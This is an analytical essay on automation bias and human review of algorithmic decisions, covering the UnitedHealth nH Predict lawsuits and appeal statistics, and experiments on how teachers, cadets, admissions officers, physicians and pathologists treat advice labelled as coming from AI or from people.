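UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth manages care after a hospital stay for members of Medicare Advantage plans. These private plans provide the benefits of Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. naviHealth's nH Predict tool compares a patient with past patients to estimate, among other things, how long the patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility.

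UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says that nH Predict does not decide coverage. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve a longer stay, but only about 122 medical directors can refuse one. The coordinators refer doubtful cases to the directors, who the company says do not rely on nH Predict when they refuse a stay.

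On paper, this arrangement makes it harder to refuse than to approve. However, UnitedHealth also says coordinators use the tool to help set the dates on which they review whether a patient still needs to be there. The prediction could therefore affect a refusal through the timing of the review, even if the doctor never sees it. Coordinators make the final decision on these dates, and nobody outside the company has shown how often they depart from the tool's estimate.

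The more serious allegation is that staff were under pressure to match the predicted lengths of stay. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, published in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the industry, describes internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days. Staff who missed it reportedly risked discipline. For a 20-day stay, 1% is about five hours, so the target presumably applied to an average. If a coordinator has 20 patients with predicted stays of 20 days each, the target allows four extra days across all 400. If one patient gets an infection and needs 14 more days, the coordinator has to cut ten days from the other 19 patients' stays to meet the target.

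A coordinator in that position would have a reason to question other patients' stays, whatever she thought of the predictions. Arni and Körtner could only infer that caseworkers in Fribourg feared blame for missing a prediction. A written target would make the threat explicit, but no court has yet established how naviHealth used its target.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The plaintiffs claim that patients who appeal overturn more than 90% of claim denials and more than 80% of refusals of advance approval, according to Skilled Nursing News' *Lawsuit Against UnitedHealth Over AI-Based Denials of Post-Acute Care Moves Ahead* (2025). Social media posts have recast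 this success rate on appeal as a "90% error rate" for the AI.

The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Let *s* be the share of denials that patients appeal and *r* the share of those appeals that succeed. Even if every appeal reached the right answer, the share of all denials that were wrong, *e*, could lie anywhere in this range:

*sr* ≤ *e* ≤ *sr* + (1 − *s*)

The error rate is at its lower limit if every denial nobody appealed was right, and at its upper limit if every one was wrong. With *s* = 0.002 and *r* = 0.9, these limits are 0.18% and 99.98%.

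The people who appeal are unlikely to be typical. They may have the strongest cases, which would make denials in general look worse than they are, but many patients with equally strong cases may be too ill to appeal. Insurers can also reverse a denial because new documents arrive or because a dispute isn't worth the cost. The plaintiffs themselves accuse UnitedHealth of granting late-stage appeals to stop patients from completing the appeals process. If so, some reversals are legal tactics, which makes the 90% reversal rate weaker evidence of medical error.

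The 0.2% figure is also doubtful. Rogin reported the same share for PBS News Hour from federal data on 49 million insurance denials in 2021, so it may not apply to nH Predict patients.

The US health department's Office of Inspector General provides better figures in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), which covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities at 19 companies in June 2024. According to PALTmed's (2026) summary, the companies denied 12% of requests, patients or their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and 95% of those appeals succeeded. If the reversals were right, at least 17% of all denials were wrong. The share could still be as high as 99%, because most denials were never appealed. The inspector general concluded only that "some enrollees" had wrongly been denied care at first, as quoted in the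 American Medical Association's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*.

Reversal rates also vary by type of care. The American Hospital Association reports 36% for long-term care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation facilities.

HEALTH CARE un-covered reports a 97% reversal rate for nursing-facility requests handled by naviHealth. UnitedHealth Group says that coordinators stopped using the nH Predict algorithm for advance approvals in May 2023, a year before these decisions. If so, the algorithm cannot have caused these denials, and removing an algorithm will not by itself make a company's reviews reliable.

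A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the insurer began using the contractor naviHealth and its tool, nH Predict, in 2019. Because UnitedHealth began using both together, the increase cannot be attributed to the tool alone.

### The lawsuits and the state laws

By late 2026, neither lawsuit had produced a finding that the insurer's system wrongly denied claims. In the UnitedHealth case, Judge John Tunheim ruled in February 2025 that federal law displaced most of the plaintiffs' claims. He let two contract claims continue, as The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025) reports. Those two claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions.

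The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the design of nH Predict, including whether the company meant the tool to replace physicians' decisions. UnitedHealth must also produce records on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators, but not the tool's source code. The magistrate judge did not rule on whether nH Predict decides coverage. Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask for class-action status, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

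In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits in the Cigna case because, according to Thomson Reuters, the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. He let some plaintiffs continue with claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to act in members' interests, because Cigna's own rules called for a doctor to evaluate medical need (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025). On 30 October 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to approve a class of 3 million people (Hoff, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, 2026).

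Both cases now depend heavily on whether a doctor really made the decision. The plaintiffs could win without anyone working out how many denials were medically wrong.

The same question arises under state law. When ProPublica described PxDx to Maryland's insurance regulator in 2023, officials replied that a medical director who was "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would have difficulty meeting the state's requirement for an objective and flexible review. California already required a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of claims. Since January 2025, its Physicians Make Decisions Act has also allowed only a licensed physician or another qualified clinician to deny claims on medical grounds. An Arizona law in force since July 2026 requires the medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent medical judgment.

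Arizona's wording is more useful against batch approval because it requires individual review, which a regulator could check against the time logs. A rule about who decides might change very little, since doctors already signed every PxDx refusal. State laws of either kind may still not help patients like Lokken, because federal law can override them for Medicare Advantage plans, as it did with most of the claims in his family's case.

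## Experiments comparing algorithmic advice with human advice

The judges, caseworkers and claims doctors described so far all got their advice from software. People also follow bad advice from other people, such as a senior colleague who has misread a file, so these cases cannot show whether reviewers defer to algorithms in particular or to any recommendation. To find out, researchers have to give people the same advice and change only where it appears to come from.

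### Deference to advice and deference to machines

The flight simulator experiments compared people who had an automated aid with people who had none, which combines two effects. Take a particular mistake. Let *n* be the share of people who make it without advice, *h* the share who make it when a person recommends it, and *m* the share who make it when a machine does. Then:

*m* − *n* = (*h* − *n*) + (*m* − *h*)

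Here *h* − *n* is deference to advice in general, and *m* − *h* is the extra deference to machines. If 10% of people make the mistake unaided (*n*), 30% make it on a colleague's advice (*h*) and 33% make it on a computer's (*m*), then the computer's advice adds 23 percentage points of error, of which 20 come from deference to advice in general and 3 from the adviser being a computer.

The two parts call for different remedies. If *m* − *h* is large, it might help to teach reviewers that software makes mistakes. If it is small, that lesson doesn't address the problem, and the institution would do better to change how reviewers receive recommendations from any source.

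Algorithms could still do harm even if *m* − *h* were small. A human adviser who misunderstands a rule affects only their own cases, while a faulty algorithm repeats its error in every office that uses it. Reviewers who defer equally to both will therefore let the algorithm's error spread much further.

### Three Dutch experiments

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc estimated *m* − *h* in three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 people saw a prediction of a teacher's performance, attributed to either an algorithm or a human expert, along with evidence that contradicted it. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The result was the same in a second experiment with 904 people and a third with 1,345 civil servants.

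Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no automation bias, by which they mean that participants did not defer more to the algorithm than to a human adviser. Participants could still have relied too much on both sources, and the experiments cannot rule this out because every group received a prediction.

The earlier result about teachers with Moroccan-sounding names came from the second experiment. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this pattern selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. They also found it when the scores came from a human expert. If an institution buys an algorithm to get rid of prejudice, its staff may therefore still apply the advice in a prejudiced way, as they might have with a colleague's.

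But the civil servants did not show selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran this third experiment soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly pursued thousands of families for fraud with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. They suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but they proposed it to explain a result they had not expected, and civil servants may differ from the public in other ways. The third sample was also the largest, so a shortage of participants does not obviously explain the result. Selective adherence remains uncertain because it appeared in one experiment but not in another, whereas all three experiments found no extra deference to the algorithm.

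In *'Just like I thought'*, an experiment with a realistic mock predictive policing system, Dutch police officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own professional judgment. Explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust. An officer who follows advice he already agrees with isn't really deferring to it, since he would probably have done the same anyway. Officers who reject advice that contradicts their judgment will catch some of the system's errors but will seldom use its advice to correct their own.

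### Choosing an algorithm and then correcting it

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, studied people's choice of adviser separately from their use of its advice. Their 292 participants in Switzerland, mostly students, had to predict American high school students' percentiles in a national maths test. A percentile of 70 would mean that the student did better than 70% of test-takers. Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as family background and favourite subject.

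Before each block of five students, participants chose whether to get recommendations from a statistical model or from another person. Sele and Chugunova told them that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average, and selected the recommendations so that the two never differed by more than 2 percentiles. One group had to submit the recommendation unchanged, while the other could adjust it first.

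Participants who had to submit the recommendation unchanged chose the algorithm over human advice 66% of the time. When participants could adjust the recommendation, this share was 7 percentage points higher. Since both sources were equally accurate, these choices showed a preference for the algorithm, the opposite of the algorithm aversion found in some earlier experiments.

The preference mattered much less once participants saw the recommendation. They were about equally likely to adjust recommendations from either source. When they changed one, they moved the algorithm's number by about 10.5 percentiles and the other person's by about 11.4. Sele and Chugunova regard this gap as automation bias. It is statistically significant but smaller than 1 percentile, in a task where the typical error was 18 percentiles.

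The experiment also offers a little evidence against strong default effects. Participants changed the recommendation 63% of the time, even though it was already filled in on the screen and accepting it took no effort. These changes did not improve accuracy. Final predictions were off by an average of 18.0 percentiles in the group that could adjust them, compared with 17.4 in the group that could not. The first group was nevertheless more confident in its predictions.

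Participants were also less likely to intervene when the recommendation was badly wrong. Sele and Chugunova counted the worst quarter of recommendations, those at least 26 percentiles off, as large errors. Participants adjusted 60% of the large errors and 64% of the other recommendations, and their adjustments to the large errors were smaller (9.6 percentiles compared with 11.3). The pattern was the same whether the advice came from the model or from a person.

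Sele and Chugunova conclude that human monitors failed as an "emergency brake". They did fail, but it would be unfair to blame inattention, because they had only the nine facts that the model used. A reviewer who has only the information the algorithm uses has little chance of catching its worst mistakes. If a student's profile suggests the 50th percentile but the student scored at the 85th, the recommendation is 35 percentiles off, and the profile may contain no sign of the error. The hotline staff in Allegheny County, who had the telephone call and the family's records to go on, did better with wrong scores.

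### When people can look things up

Letting reviewers search for more evidence, an obvious remedy, can increase their confidence in wrong answers. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia and colleagues (2025) tested oversight protocols, which are procedures for helping people check the answers of an AI system that may know more than they do. Participants knew that the system was right most of the time but not always. In the second of two studies, they became more confident in the system's answers after doing online research, even when those answers were wrong.

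Researching a wrong answer should, on average, make people less confident in it. The opposite result suggests that participants looked mainly for supporting evidence or gave it more weight. They might well research a colleague's answer in the same one-sided way, but the study did not test this. In the first study, showing arguments for both possible answers helped people when the system was wrong but gave no advantage overall.

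### The same wrong grade with two labels

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with five answers, each already marked correct or incorrect, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. The grade was always wrong, and the marked answers gave teachers all the information they needed to spot the error. Some teachers saw four correct answers, so the student deserved an 8 and the grade was too harsh. Others saw one correct answer, so the student deserved a 2 and the grade was too lenient. Within each group, a random half were told that a colleague had given the grade and the other half that an AI system had.

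The researchers then measured how far each teacher's own grade was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points off in either case.

| Suggested grade | Average error, colleague's label | Average error, AI label | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points | +0.30, significant |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points | −0.11, not significant |

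Teachers corrected an unfairly low grade less when they thought an AI had given it. For grades that were too high, the AI label made no detectable difference, and the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. The headline of Monash University's press release about the experiment, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, is much broader than these results support.

The effect is also modest. The paper's headline figure, a 22% larger error, comes from a difference of 0.30 points after adjusting for differences between the teachers, their subjects and their counties. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. The estimate for lenient grades is imprecise, and its margin of error includes an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. A combined analysis found that the label mattered more when the grade was harsh, which is better evidence that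 the two situations differ.

Most of the error also occurred when the suggested grade was labelled as a colleague's. Even with a checklist that revealed the answer, teachers' grades were off by almost 1.4 points on average after they saw a colleague's harsh grade. Some of that error may be *h* − *n*, the effect of seeing any suggested grade, but the experiment could not confirm this because it had no group without a suggestion. *Teacher Biases and AI* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, 2026) describes a registered trial in which some teachers will grade without AI, which should show how much AI support changes grading errors.

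Goulas and his co-authors suggest that harshness matters because teachers take a strict grade as a sign of competence, but the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. In their statistical analysis, teachers' ratings of the grader's ability account for about 73% of the effect. Teachers gave those ratings after they had graded the exercise, however, so they may have been justifying their own grades. They also rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both situations, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the AI label made the grader seem more competent.

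The teachers were also somewhat unwilling to let AI grade, averaging −1.0 on a scale from −5 to +5. In this they resembled the Polish clerks who thought little of profiling but accepted it anyway. The label effect was clearest among younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, although the differences between subgroups are too uncertain to rely on. Institutions should at least not assume that the employees most confident with technology will make the best reviewers.

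### West Point cadets and the public

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) varied both the source of the advice and how well tested it was. They gave 236 US Army cadets at West Point the aircraft task that Horowitz and Kahn had earlier given to 9,000 people in nine countries. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

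Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still in testing. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. Participants could keep their first answer or switch.

| Share who switched after advice | Public | Cadets |
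|---|---|---|
| From an AI | 12.1% | 6.5% |
| From a human analyst | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| From a well-tested source | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| From a source still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |

The source of the advice made no statistically significant difference in either group. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the source was well tested, while testing made little difference to the public. Another table in the paper puts the overall switching rates at about double these figures, so the comparisons are more reliable than the rates themselves.

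The lack of a significant difference here is only weak evidence that people treat the two sources alike. Reliably detecting a real gap between 11.1% and 12.1% would take roughly 16,000 decisions for each source, and the public group made about 6,250 decisions with advice in total. In the full sample of 9,000 people, the differences between the types of advice were statistically significant. People may well defer slightly more to an AI, but a gap of one percentage point would explain very little of the deference that worries regulators.

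In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the public switched to a wrong AI answer in 9.0% of trials and cadets in 3.9%. The paper reports about as many trials as 702 people would complete in all the easier rounds with AI advice, so these percentages seem to include trials where the advice was right. If half the advice was wrong, the public switched to the AI's answer in about 18% of the trials with wrong advice and cadets in about 8%.

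Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI may explain the gap, though they say they cannot prove it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, when guessing would give 50%. People who are almost guessing have more reason to take advice than people who can recognise the aircraft themselves. If this explains the gap, training in the task itself may help reviewers more than a course on automation bias.

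The groups also took the survey at different times, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar. Men made up 72% of the cadets and 43% of the public respondents. The 3.9% and 9.0% figures cover only advice from an AI, so they cannot show whether cadets would have resisted a human analyst's mistakes equally well.

### Admissions officers and two conflicting scores

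All these experiments used invented decisions. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) studied real ones, using 19,545 applications to a selective American university in the 2022 admissions round. Showing admissions officers a deliberately wrong score would have been unethical because applicants could have lost a place, so the researchers built two models that were about equally accurate and randomly chose which model's score the officers saw.

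Each score ran from 1 to 10 and reflected the applicant's predicted chance of admission. The models gave different scores to 73% of applicants, which means that many applicants got a better or worse score by chance. If officers deferred to the score, the lucky applicants should have been admitted more often. Let *Y* be 1 for an admitted applicant and 0 for a rejected one. The researchers estimated what they call algorithmic sensitivity:

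sensitivity = average *Y* with the higher score shown − average *Y* with the lower score shown

The result was 0.42 percentage points, which chance could easily explain. Larger gaps between the two scores did not produce consistently larger effects.

Lee and colleagues conclude that which score officers saw largely did not affect their decisions. The difference of 0.42 percentage points is small in absolute terms, but only about 4% of the applicants on whom the models disagreed were admitted, so it is a relative increase of about a tenth. The data cannot rule out an effect of about 1 percentage point, which would raise a typical applicant's chances by a quarter. In nearly half of the disagreements, the scores were only one step apart, and an officer who treats a 6 and a 7 alike may still take a 10 seriously.

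The experiment had no human adviser and no group without scores, so it measures neither *h* nor *n* and cannot show whether having a score, rather than none, changed decisions. It does show that an expert's decision need not follow a score. The university presented the score as a rough guide to where officers should focus, and officers also had essays and recommendation letters. Kentucky's judges, who reacted strongly, received an explicit recommendation and had to give a reason for departing from it. That difference may matter more than any difference between judges and admissions officers, although no experiment here varied it.

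### Payment, stakes and realism

Participants in these experiments had very different reasons to get the answer right.

| Study | Reward | When the advice appeared | Who bore the consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sele and Chugunova | Up to 15 Swiss francs for accuracy | Before the participant's own answer | Participant, through the bonus |
| Goulas and colleagues | €0.50 to charity per completed survey | Before the participant's own answer | Nobody |
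| Kahn and colleagues (cadets) | Course credit for completing the survey | After the participant's first answer | Nobody |
| Lee and colleagues | None beyond the job itself | Alongside the application | Real applicants |

Without a reward for accuracy, some teachers will hurry. They may not count the ticks on the checklist, and will then stay close to the suggested grade whether it is labelled as coming from the AI or the colleague. This would exaggerate deference to advice in general. Hurrying cannot by itself create a difference between the AI and the colleague, because the labels were assigned at random. But it can make a difference larger, because teachers who have not looked at the evidence have little except the label to go on.

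Even the Swiss participants had only a weak incentive to think long and hard about each prediction. Their bonus depended on one of their 20 predictions, chosen at random, and fell by 3 francs for each additional 5 percentiles of error. Improving a single prediction by 5 percentiles was therefore worth 0.15 francs on average.

Paying participants for accuracy doesn't always make an experiment more realistic, though. It shows how well people can review when they benefit from being right, but many employers reward something else, as Cigna's monthly scorecards on its doctors' speed suggest. An experiment about such a workplace would have to pay people for each case they finish and check whether they still caught errors.

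Real stakes could change the results in either direction. A teacher whose own pupil would receive the unfair grade might check it more carefully. But a real reviewer may also fear blame for departing from the official system, as some caseworkers apparently did, while survey participants have no such worry. This fear could plausibly make *m* − *h* larger at work than in experiments. A reviewer can tell a supervisor that a colleague made a mistake, whereas rejecting the system that the whole office uses may look like breaking the rules. None of these experiments tested this.

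Expertise matters less than one might expect. Experienced teachers missed an error that they could have caught with simple arithmetic, and civil servants treated algorithmic and human advice the same way, as the Dutch public had. Researchers disagree about whether physicians do better when the wrong information concerns a patient. The cadet results suggest that skill at the specific task matters more than professional status, but the comparison with the public involved too many other differences to be conclusive.

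Another difference is that the cadets and the public gave an answer before seeing any advice, while the Greek teachers saw the suggested grade first. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues found in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024) that wrong advice is harder to resist when people see it before answering, so this difference in timing could explain part of the contrast between the cadets and the teachers.

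A better test would add a human adviser to the realistic setting of the admissions experiment. An office could find an experienced employee whose recommendations had proved about as accurate as an algorithm's, then randomly show each reviewer recommendations from one or the other, labelled with their true source. No reviewer would receive advice known to be inferior, and all would face their usual deadlines, supervisors and fear of blame.

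## Physicians given wrong AI diagnoses

The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve an AI system's output before using it, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). Physicians who have a patient's history and test results can check a diagnosis against much more information than Cigna's claims doctors had, so human review should be more reliable in medicine than in most settings.

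*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a study from the summer of 2025 in which Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and several colleagues tested whether physicians in Pakistan would catch wrong AI diagnoses. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT, and the course had covered how to evaluate a model's answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could read a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o on each one. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

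Physicians who got the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who got the altered set scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians given the altered set also chose the right diagnosis less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%.

In the marking scheme registered for *Trust or Verify?* (Lahore University of Management Sciences, 2025), physicians' main score includes points for three plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, their final choice and sensible next steps. A physician could therefore reach the right diagnosis but still lose points for repeating ChatGPT's bad evidence.

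The average also understates the effect of the wrong advice in the altered cases, because both groups saw the same advice in the other three. If the groups did equally well on those three, the whole gap of 11.6 points came from half the cases, where it would have been about 23 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the rest were unaffected, physicians who read a wrong recommendation lost about 33 points on that case. This estimate is rough, because a physician who caught one planted error might have distrusted good advice in the next case.

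Wrong advice still influenced physicians after twenty hours of training. The training may have helped, but the trial could not measure this because every participant had taken it.

### Wrong advice from any source

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that wrong information from any source has this effect. A mistaken diagnosis in a referral letter can also mislead a physician, and nobody would call that automation bias.

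They are right about the limits of the trial. Both groups got their advice from ChatGPT, so the comparison says nothing about machines in particular. The trial also had no group working without advice, which makes it hard to say how much harm the wrong advice did. As before, *m* is the error rate with a machine's wrong advice and *n* the rate with no advice. Let *g* be the rate with good advice. The trial measured the difference between *m* and *g*:

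*m* − *g* = (*m* − *n*) + (*n* − *g*)

If *m* is the misdiagnosis rate with wrong advice and *n* is the rate without advice, only *m* − *n* of the gap between physicians given wrong advice and those given good advice is harm done by the wrong advice. The rest is the help that good advice would have provided. Suppose 40% of physicians misdiagnose a case with wrong advice and 10% with good advice. The wrong advice added 5 percentage points of error if 35% would have misdiagnosed the case alone, but 28 points if only 12% would have.

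An earlier American trial suggests that good AI advice may help physicians only a little. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some of their 50 physicians access to a language model. Those physicians scored 76%, compared with 74% for physicians using conventional resources. If good advice adds so little, harm from wrong advice accounts for most of the gap in the Pakistani trial. But the American physicians had to write their own queries to the model, while the Pakistani ones got a finished recommendation, which is probably easier to use.

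In the American trial, the model alone scored 16 points higher than physicians working without it, so physicians who had access to it evidently did not benefit from most of that advantage. The review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* likewise reports that physicians often dismiss accurate recommendations in favour of their first impressions.

Two more groups of physicians would settle the dispute with Zwaan and her co-authors. One would get the same flawed recommendations, word for word, presented as a human colleague's opinion. If those physicians did just as badly, the problem would be wrong advice in general. The other group would get no advice, to show how much harm wrong advice from either source does.

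Such a trial would have to be much larger. The Pakistani researchers planned for 25 physicians in each group, enough to detect a difference of 8 points. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of physicians needed, so detecting a 2-point difference between human and machine advice would take 16 times as many, or about 400 per group. Other experiments mostly found small differences between the two sources, which a trial with 22 physicians per group would probably miss.

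Patients with a wrong diagnosis are no better off just because a colleague's mistake could have led to the same result. A hospital that buys diagnostic software adds another source of wrong information to every case, so it has to ask whether the software's good advice makes up for that.

### Pathologists before and after AI advice

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured how experts performed without AI help. Its 28 participants, nearly all of them pathologists and most with over 15 years' experience, estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Some genetic tests need a minimum share of tumour cells, such as 25% for direct DNA sequencing. If a pathologist overestimates the share in a sample that is below the minimum, the test may miss a mutation.

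The experts judged 20 images alone, then judged them again two weeks later with an AI's prediction on the screen. The predictions came unaltered from a real detection model, which was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of the 25% line. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, an expert switched to the AI's side of the line. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Those 38 are 7% of the estimates made with AI, close to the 6% to 11% that an earlier review found in other medical fields.

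The 7% is a share of all estimates, including the many where the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start, so it is not the chance that an expert follows wrong advice. If there had been 100 estimates where the AI was wrong and the expert had been right without its help, the experts would have followed the AI in 38% of them.

Harmful switches outnumbered helpful ones, but the AI improved the estimates on average. Without a time limit, the average distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 points to 11.7. Both results can be true because an expert who moves from 70% to 50% when the truth is 45% gets much closer without crossing the threshold for the test. An expert who moves from 24% to 26% barely changes the estimate but changes whether the sample qualifies, which matters more to a patient waiting for the test.

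Some of the 38 switches would probably have happened without the AI. Pathologists often disagree about these percentages, and the same pathologist may well give a slightly different answer two weeks later. Measuring how many switches the AI caused would have required some of the experts to repeat the task without it.

### Ten seconds per image

Half the images in each round came with a ten-second countdown. There were 19 harmful switches in the 280 estimates made with the countdown and 19 in the 280 made without it. If heavy workloads make reviewers defer more, the countdown should have increased the number of harmful switches.

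The errors looked worse under time pressure. After a harmful switch, the expert's estimate was off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 points without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, but each average comes from only 19 estimates, which vary a lot. The difference of 8.4 points has a standard error of roughly 6, calculated from the reported spread, so it could easily be due to chance.

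There is better evidence that the experts leaned on the AI more when they were short of time. A common measure is the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

An expert who first estimates 20%, sees the AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has moved halfway toward it, which is a weight of 0.5. On a version of this measure limited to values between 0 and 1, the average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference.

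The average of two independent estimates by equally good judges is usually the best guess, so moving halfway is not in itself a bias. More worryingly, the experts still moved towards the AI's predictions, although less, when these were worse than their own first estimates. They apparently had some sense of when the AI was wrong, but not enough to ignore it.

More experienced experts relied on the AI less, and the average weight fell by about 0.06 with each step up a four-step scale of experience. This is a little more hopeful than Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that expertise gives no protection. However, only two participants had less than five years' experience, and relying less on the AI also means making less use of it when it is right. The experts also relied on it more when they felt more confident about their AI-assisted answers. This may be because confidence makes people less careful,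 or just because agreeing with the AI is reassuring.

A countdown also differs from the pressure of an ordinary working day, which usually comes from the number of samples waiting and leaves pathologists free to decide which ones to spend longer on. In this task, every image got the same ten seconds, and there were only 20 images, too few to show what happens to attention after several hundred.

### Telling people that the AI makes mistakes

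Warnings are easy to give, so they are a natural remedy to try first. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments on warnings in a simulated medical task, with students and online volunteers playing the part of clinicians. It also cites several earlier studies in which wrong AI suggestions led people into mistakes in healthcare, including a 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues.

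The participants diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue with dark and light cells. In one version, a sample was positive if most of its cells were dark. A label above each picture gave the AI's diagnosis. The AI was right for 50 of the 60 samples and always wrong for one type, in which the majority was only 60 to 40. The participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

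In the first experiment, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third group read nothing about its accuracy. The other two experiments used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misclassified the type of sample the AI got wrong.

| Experiment | Group | Errors with AI on | Errors after AI went off |
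|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 people) | Told "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | Told "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Told nothing | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 people) | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 (243 people) | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | Warning, but never had AI | 4% | 6% |

Warnings appeared effective in the first two experiments. The third repeated the second with an extra group, and the warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. Vicente and Matute say that a simple message may not be enough. They also recommend stating the error rate instead of the accuracy, but the evidence for this is weak because the difference between the groups given each figure was not statistically significant.

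The group that never had the AI provides the clearest measure of harm in these medical experiments. People who worked alone misclassified 4% of the difficult samples, while people who saw the AI's wrong label misclassified about a third, although the task was only to judge which colour was more common. As in the flight simulators, they followed advice they could have checked at a glance. The experiment had no human adviser for comparison, so Zwaan and her co-authors could make the same objection here.

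Not knowing that the AI could be wrong does not explain these errors. In the first experiment, people who had been told nothing guessed afterwards that the AI was wrong 22% of the time; the true figure was 17%. They had noticed that it made mistakes and still followed many of them. Knowing the overall error rate helps a reviewer decide how suspicious to be on average, but it is little help in judging a particular sample.

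The experiments also cannot show the downside of a warning. People were almost always right about the easier samples, with or without the AI, so distrusting it could do little harm. In a clinic where the AI often corrects physicians, a warning that made them more suspicious of all its advice could do more harm than good.

In the third experiment, people who had used the AI without a warning also continued to make its mistake after it was removed, and did so more often than people who had never used it. People who had been warned did not differ significantly from either group. The warning may have reduced this lasting effect, but the experiment doesn't establish that it did.

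### A traffic light beside each recommendation

A hospital could tell physicians which AI recommendations to doubt instead of warning them about AI in general. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this with 72 physicians in a second randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. As in the first trial, the physicians had training in AI and diagnosed six cases. The recommendations came from the newer ChatGPT-5.1 and contained planted errors in three cases. This time all the physicians received the flawed recommendations, and half also received a two-part nudge.

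One part was a figure for ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test questions, placed above the recommendation to remind physicians that it could be wrong. The other was a numerical rating of the particular recommendation, with a coloured light. Lahore University of Management Sciences explained in the trial's registration how the light would work. Three language models each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average sets the colour:

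- red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy
- orange if it is above that but below 100%
- green only if it is 100%

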